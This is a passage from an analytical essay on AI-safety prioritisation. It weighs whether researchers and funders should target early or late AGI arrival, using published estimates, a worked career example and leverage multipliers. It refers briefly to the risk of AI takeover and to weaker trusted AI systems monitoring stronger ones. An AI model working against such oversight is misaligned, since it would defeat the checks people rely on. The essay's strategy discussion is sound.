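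| Published value of V | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

By Taylor's estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. By MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. Both of them value the 2045 scenario less than the 2035 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. (Taylor's published total for 2045 looks too low. Her four probabilities multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which makes the 2035 scenario worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, instead of the published 93%.)

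Leaving aside how likely the two scenarios are, someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by at least 29% or 54% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. For example, if she could reduce it by one percentage point in 2035, she would need to reduce it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in 2027.

A researcher could easily clear that hurdle, because the growth of the field alone might make her early work two to six times as valuable. The hurdle is also small compared with the effect of a schedule correction. When the invented forecaster multiplies every date by 1.6, her odds of arrival within three years fall by a factor of almost three.

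### How fragile are the estimates?

MacAskill and Taylor treat these numbers as very rough. They had expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic, but the exercise made this much less obvious to them. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given the 2027 scenario the highest value. They think the note's most important point is that V matters, rather than their estimates of it.

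The table supports their caution. Almost all of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows about people's values and their ability to reflect on them. If those two rows had the same probabilities in 2035 as in 2027, Taylor's 29% would shrink to 4% and MacAskill's 54% to 6%. Taylor calls her numbers for both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one.

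The two also disagree about V itself by a factor of almost five in 2027, mostly because MacAskill is far more pessimistic about whether people in power will have good enough values. That disagreement mostly cancels out when each compares one scenario with another, so their similar ratios don't mean they agree about much else.

The 2045 estimate depends heavily on China. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country in the 2027 scenario and a 50% chance in the 2045 one. She thinks a dominant China would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time, whereas the risk under a dominant United States falls from 22% in the 2027 scenario to 7% in the 2045 one. If China's chance stayed at 10% and the United States gained the difference, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power in 2045 would rise from 75% to about 90%. Forecasting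 which country will lead in AI in twenty years is at least as hard as forecasting when AGI will arrive.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers should concentrate on short timelines. These people can start today, and if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, there will be little time to train anyone else.

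They advise funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. On short timelines the field will probably lack skilled people more than money, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. Longer timelines give new organisations time to grow. If AI progress is also slower after automation, donors may have a long period in which they can pay AI systems to do safety research. Once one AI can do a job, a donor can hire as many equally skilled copies as she can afford, which isn't possible with people.

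MacAskill and Taylor's advice is different again for people trying to improve futures without an AI takeover. This work helps only if there is no takeover, which they think is more likely on longer timelines. More people will have worked on the problem, and slower progress would let developers use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, for instance, the same improvement would be worth one and a half times as much in 2045.

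There is a fairly good argument on the other side. Today's AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, which may make it easier to train them to act on human values, and later systems might not start from there. MacAskill and Taylor are also unsure whether people could improve the future more by working on late scenarios. Safety researchers have close ties to today's leading companies but might have very little influence over a government or Chinese project. MacAskill and Taylor therefore recommend 2045 for this kind of work only tentatively.

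### Is a master's degree worth two years?

A career decision described in *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) shows how much these weights can matter. Someone is choosing between studying for a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 and starting an entry-level policy job immediately. The degree would make her 40% more effective per year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference.

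Suppose she treats her median for transformative AI, the end of 2033, as a deadline. If she starts work now, she has seven years. If she takes the degree, she has five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is equivalent to seven years without the degree, so the two options tie.

When tlevin uses a full distribution instead of the median, the degree comes out slightly ahead. The distribution gives some value to the years after 2033, when the graduate would still have her advantage, and slightly less than full value to the years before 2033.

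At this stage, correcting the schedule can change whether the degree is worthwhile. Counting from January 2027, the invented forecaster would expect studying to lose her 1.9 years of work before AGI and gain her the equivalent of 1.5, so she should skip the degree. If she multiplies the time until every date by 1.6, she would lose 2.0 years and gain 2.1, which makes the degree slightly better. If she stretches only the time beyond year 3, the loss and the gain are almost equal.

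Planners can focus on when people will make the most important decisions instead of when transformative AI will arrive. They will make some of these decisions before AI reaches any major milestone and others well afterwards, so work doesn't become worthless the day AGI arrives. In conversation with tlevin, Greenblatt endorsed a rough division that puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

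The student misses the first 15% by studying, then gains 40% of the next two periods' combined 45%, which is 18%. The degree is now more clearly the better choice, since the 18% gain exceeds the 15% loss.

To account for leverage, tlevin multiplies the importance of the period before 2029 by three and divides the importance of the period after 2036 by three.

| Period | Importance | Multiplier | Product | Share of total |
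|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The student would lose 45 by studying now and still gain only 18, so she should take the job. tlevin compares this kind of choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

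The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey in 2024, and tlevin admits that they may be totally wrong. But the multiplier for the period before 2029 could be much lower than 3 without changing the conclusion. The degree is the better choice only if 15 × a is less than 18, where a is that multiplier, so a would have to be below 1.2. Someone who thinks early work has even a quarter more leverage would do better to skip the degree.

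The multiplier for the period after 2036 doesn't affect the verdict, because the degree is assumed to make no difference by then. If the degree's benefits lasted indefinitely, this multiplier would matter a great deal.

| How long the degree helps | Multiplier after 2036 | The degree wins if the early multiplier is below |
|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2036 | Any | 1.2 |
| Indefinitely | 1/3 | 1.6 |
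| Indefinitely | 1 | 2.3 |
| Indefinitely | 3 | 4.4 |

The bottom row might suit someone who accepts MacAskill and Taylor's advice for people trying to improve the long-term future. The degree could be worth taking for her even though early work has three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036.

A later median could also reverse the decision, but only if it moved a lot of importance out of the next two years. With the early multiplier at 3 and 2029–2036 still having 45% of the importance, the degree is the better choice only if the period before 2029 has less than 6%, instead of 15%. Multiplying every date by 1.6 cut the hypothetical forecaster's chance of AGI within two years by about two-thirds, which would be enough if importance fell in the same proportion.

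The example assumes that, apart from the effect of the degree, she is as effective in her first week as after several years. If a newcomer achieves only a third as much in her first two years as she would later, that cancels the multiplier of 3, and the degree is again the better choice. But a student would reach 2029 with two fewer years of experience than someone who took the job, which counts against the degree.

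The arguments for the multiplier are mostly about worlds where AGI arrives early, but tlevin applies it to all important decisions before 2029, including those in worlds where AGI takes another decade. Some of the arguments still apply to those decisions, since few people are working on AI policy now regardless of when AGI arrives, but the argument that early arrival is riskier does not.

The same reasoning is a stronger argument against research aimed at late arrival than against the degree. If AGI doesn't arrive early, a policy graduate can adapt to whatever has happened. But a researcher who chooses a problem in 2027 for the world of 2040 has to guess what that world will be like, and more people will probably be working on the problem by then.

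### Planning around the 30th percentile

Delaney finds the arguments for focusing on shorter timelines a bit stronger, and suggests perhaps focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast. For the invented forecaster, that is 3.3 years away. It moves to 5.3 years if she multiplies every date by 1.6, but to 3.7 years if she stretches only the time beyond year 3.

This implies that the earliest 30% of scenarios have about 2.3 times the leverage of the rest. At that ratio, their total weight (0.3 × 2.3 ≈ 0.7) equals that of the other 70%, so the 30th percentile is the median of the weighted forecast. With tlevin's multipliers, the weighted median falls early in 2030, at about the 22nd percentile of the unweighted probabilities, so they favour early work more strongly than Delaney does.

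(The ready-date rule also selects the 30th percentile when a year unprepared is 2.3 times as bad as a year of early readiness, but that rule is about when to finish one preparation, rather than which scenarios to work on.)

Delaney acknowledges that a single percentile is a poor guide for any one person. In theory, people should consider what their work would do on every timeline and weight the results by probability. He also thinks people should specialise. Those at leading AI companies or in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they share the same forecast. Different kinds of work also suit different timelines. A company's internal rules can matter within months, American policy matters on almost any timeline, and Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones.

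### Does the field already bet on early arrival?

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord strongly recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival. But he thinks AI safety specialists already do a lot of this, and may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival to betting on it. One of his reasons is that he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He is unsure, though, because it's hard to know everything the field is working on.

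Greenblatt replied that most people, or at least most of the field's best labour, should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful and do little harm if AGI came later, whereas he thought work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AGI comes early.

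Suppose work aimed at early arrival keeps 70% of its value if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival keeps 30% if AGI comes early. Early work is then the better choice whenever early arrival has more than 30% of the total weight. The threshold would be 50% if both kinds of work kept the same share of their value. With a leverage of three, the invented forecaster would choose early work under her original forecast, which gives early arrival 52% of the weight. After multiplying every date by 1.6, she would narrowly choose late work, because early arrival's weight falls to 27%.

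Greenblatt is probably right about much technical work. MacAskill and Taylor likewise expect that researchers who prepare for short timelines will form a community that can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. Other preparation for early AGI could backfire. An AI company that expects AGI soon might race to build it first, hoping to make it safe, and so bring the danger closer. Exaggerated warnings that AGI will arrive next year could also damage the field's credibility if it takes fifteen years.

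The counterargument Greenblatt found most sympathetic is that a large share of work should go to improving the future beyond preventing a takeover, and that such work has more leverage if timelines are long. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain, so he disagrees with MacAskill and Taylor less than it first appears. They also recommend that most experienced people who work on takeover focus on short timelines.

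Another of Ord's readers argued that the field doesn't prepare well even for early arrival. The reader thought that too many people work on aligning AI and too few on slowing it down, even though alignment research is less likely to succeed if time is short. The reader had also seen almost no research on how to solve the other problems of advanced AI on a short timeline. A reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of MacAskill and Taylor's note, had the opposite impression, that the field gives far too little priority to medium and long timelines. tlevin wasn't sure that the field's division of effort was far from what the leverage-weighted numbers imply.

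These people could agree on every probability and still give different advice, because the best use of one more person depends on what everyone else is doing. If each doubling of effort on a scenario does the same amount of good, the field should divide its effort in proportion to the weights, leaving crowding out of the leverage because the rule already allows for it. The value of adding one more person to a scenario is then proportional to

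share of weight / share of existing effort

Suppose early arrival has 52% of the weight. If the field already devotes 70% of its effort to early arrival, the next person does about twice as much good by working on late arrival. If the field devotes only 40%, the next person does 1.6 times as much good by working on early arrival. Ord's worry and Greenblatt's advice could therefore each be right, depending on how much of the field's effort already goes to early arrival, and neither of them has that figure.

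Delaney suggests that someone measure how the safety community divides its effort between timelines. That would be difficult, since a lot of work helps on several timelines and grants and jobs rarely specify one. One of his readers proposed a table with specific projects as rows, ranges of arrival dates as columns, and a rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. Comparing the table with where people work would show which high-leverage projects have too few people. Projects rated high in every column would be good choices for anyone very unsure about the date.
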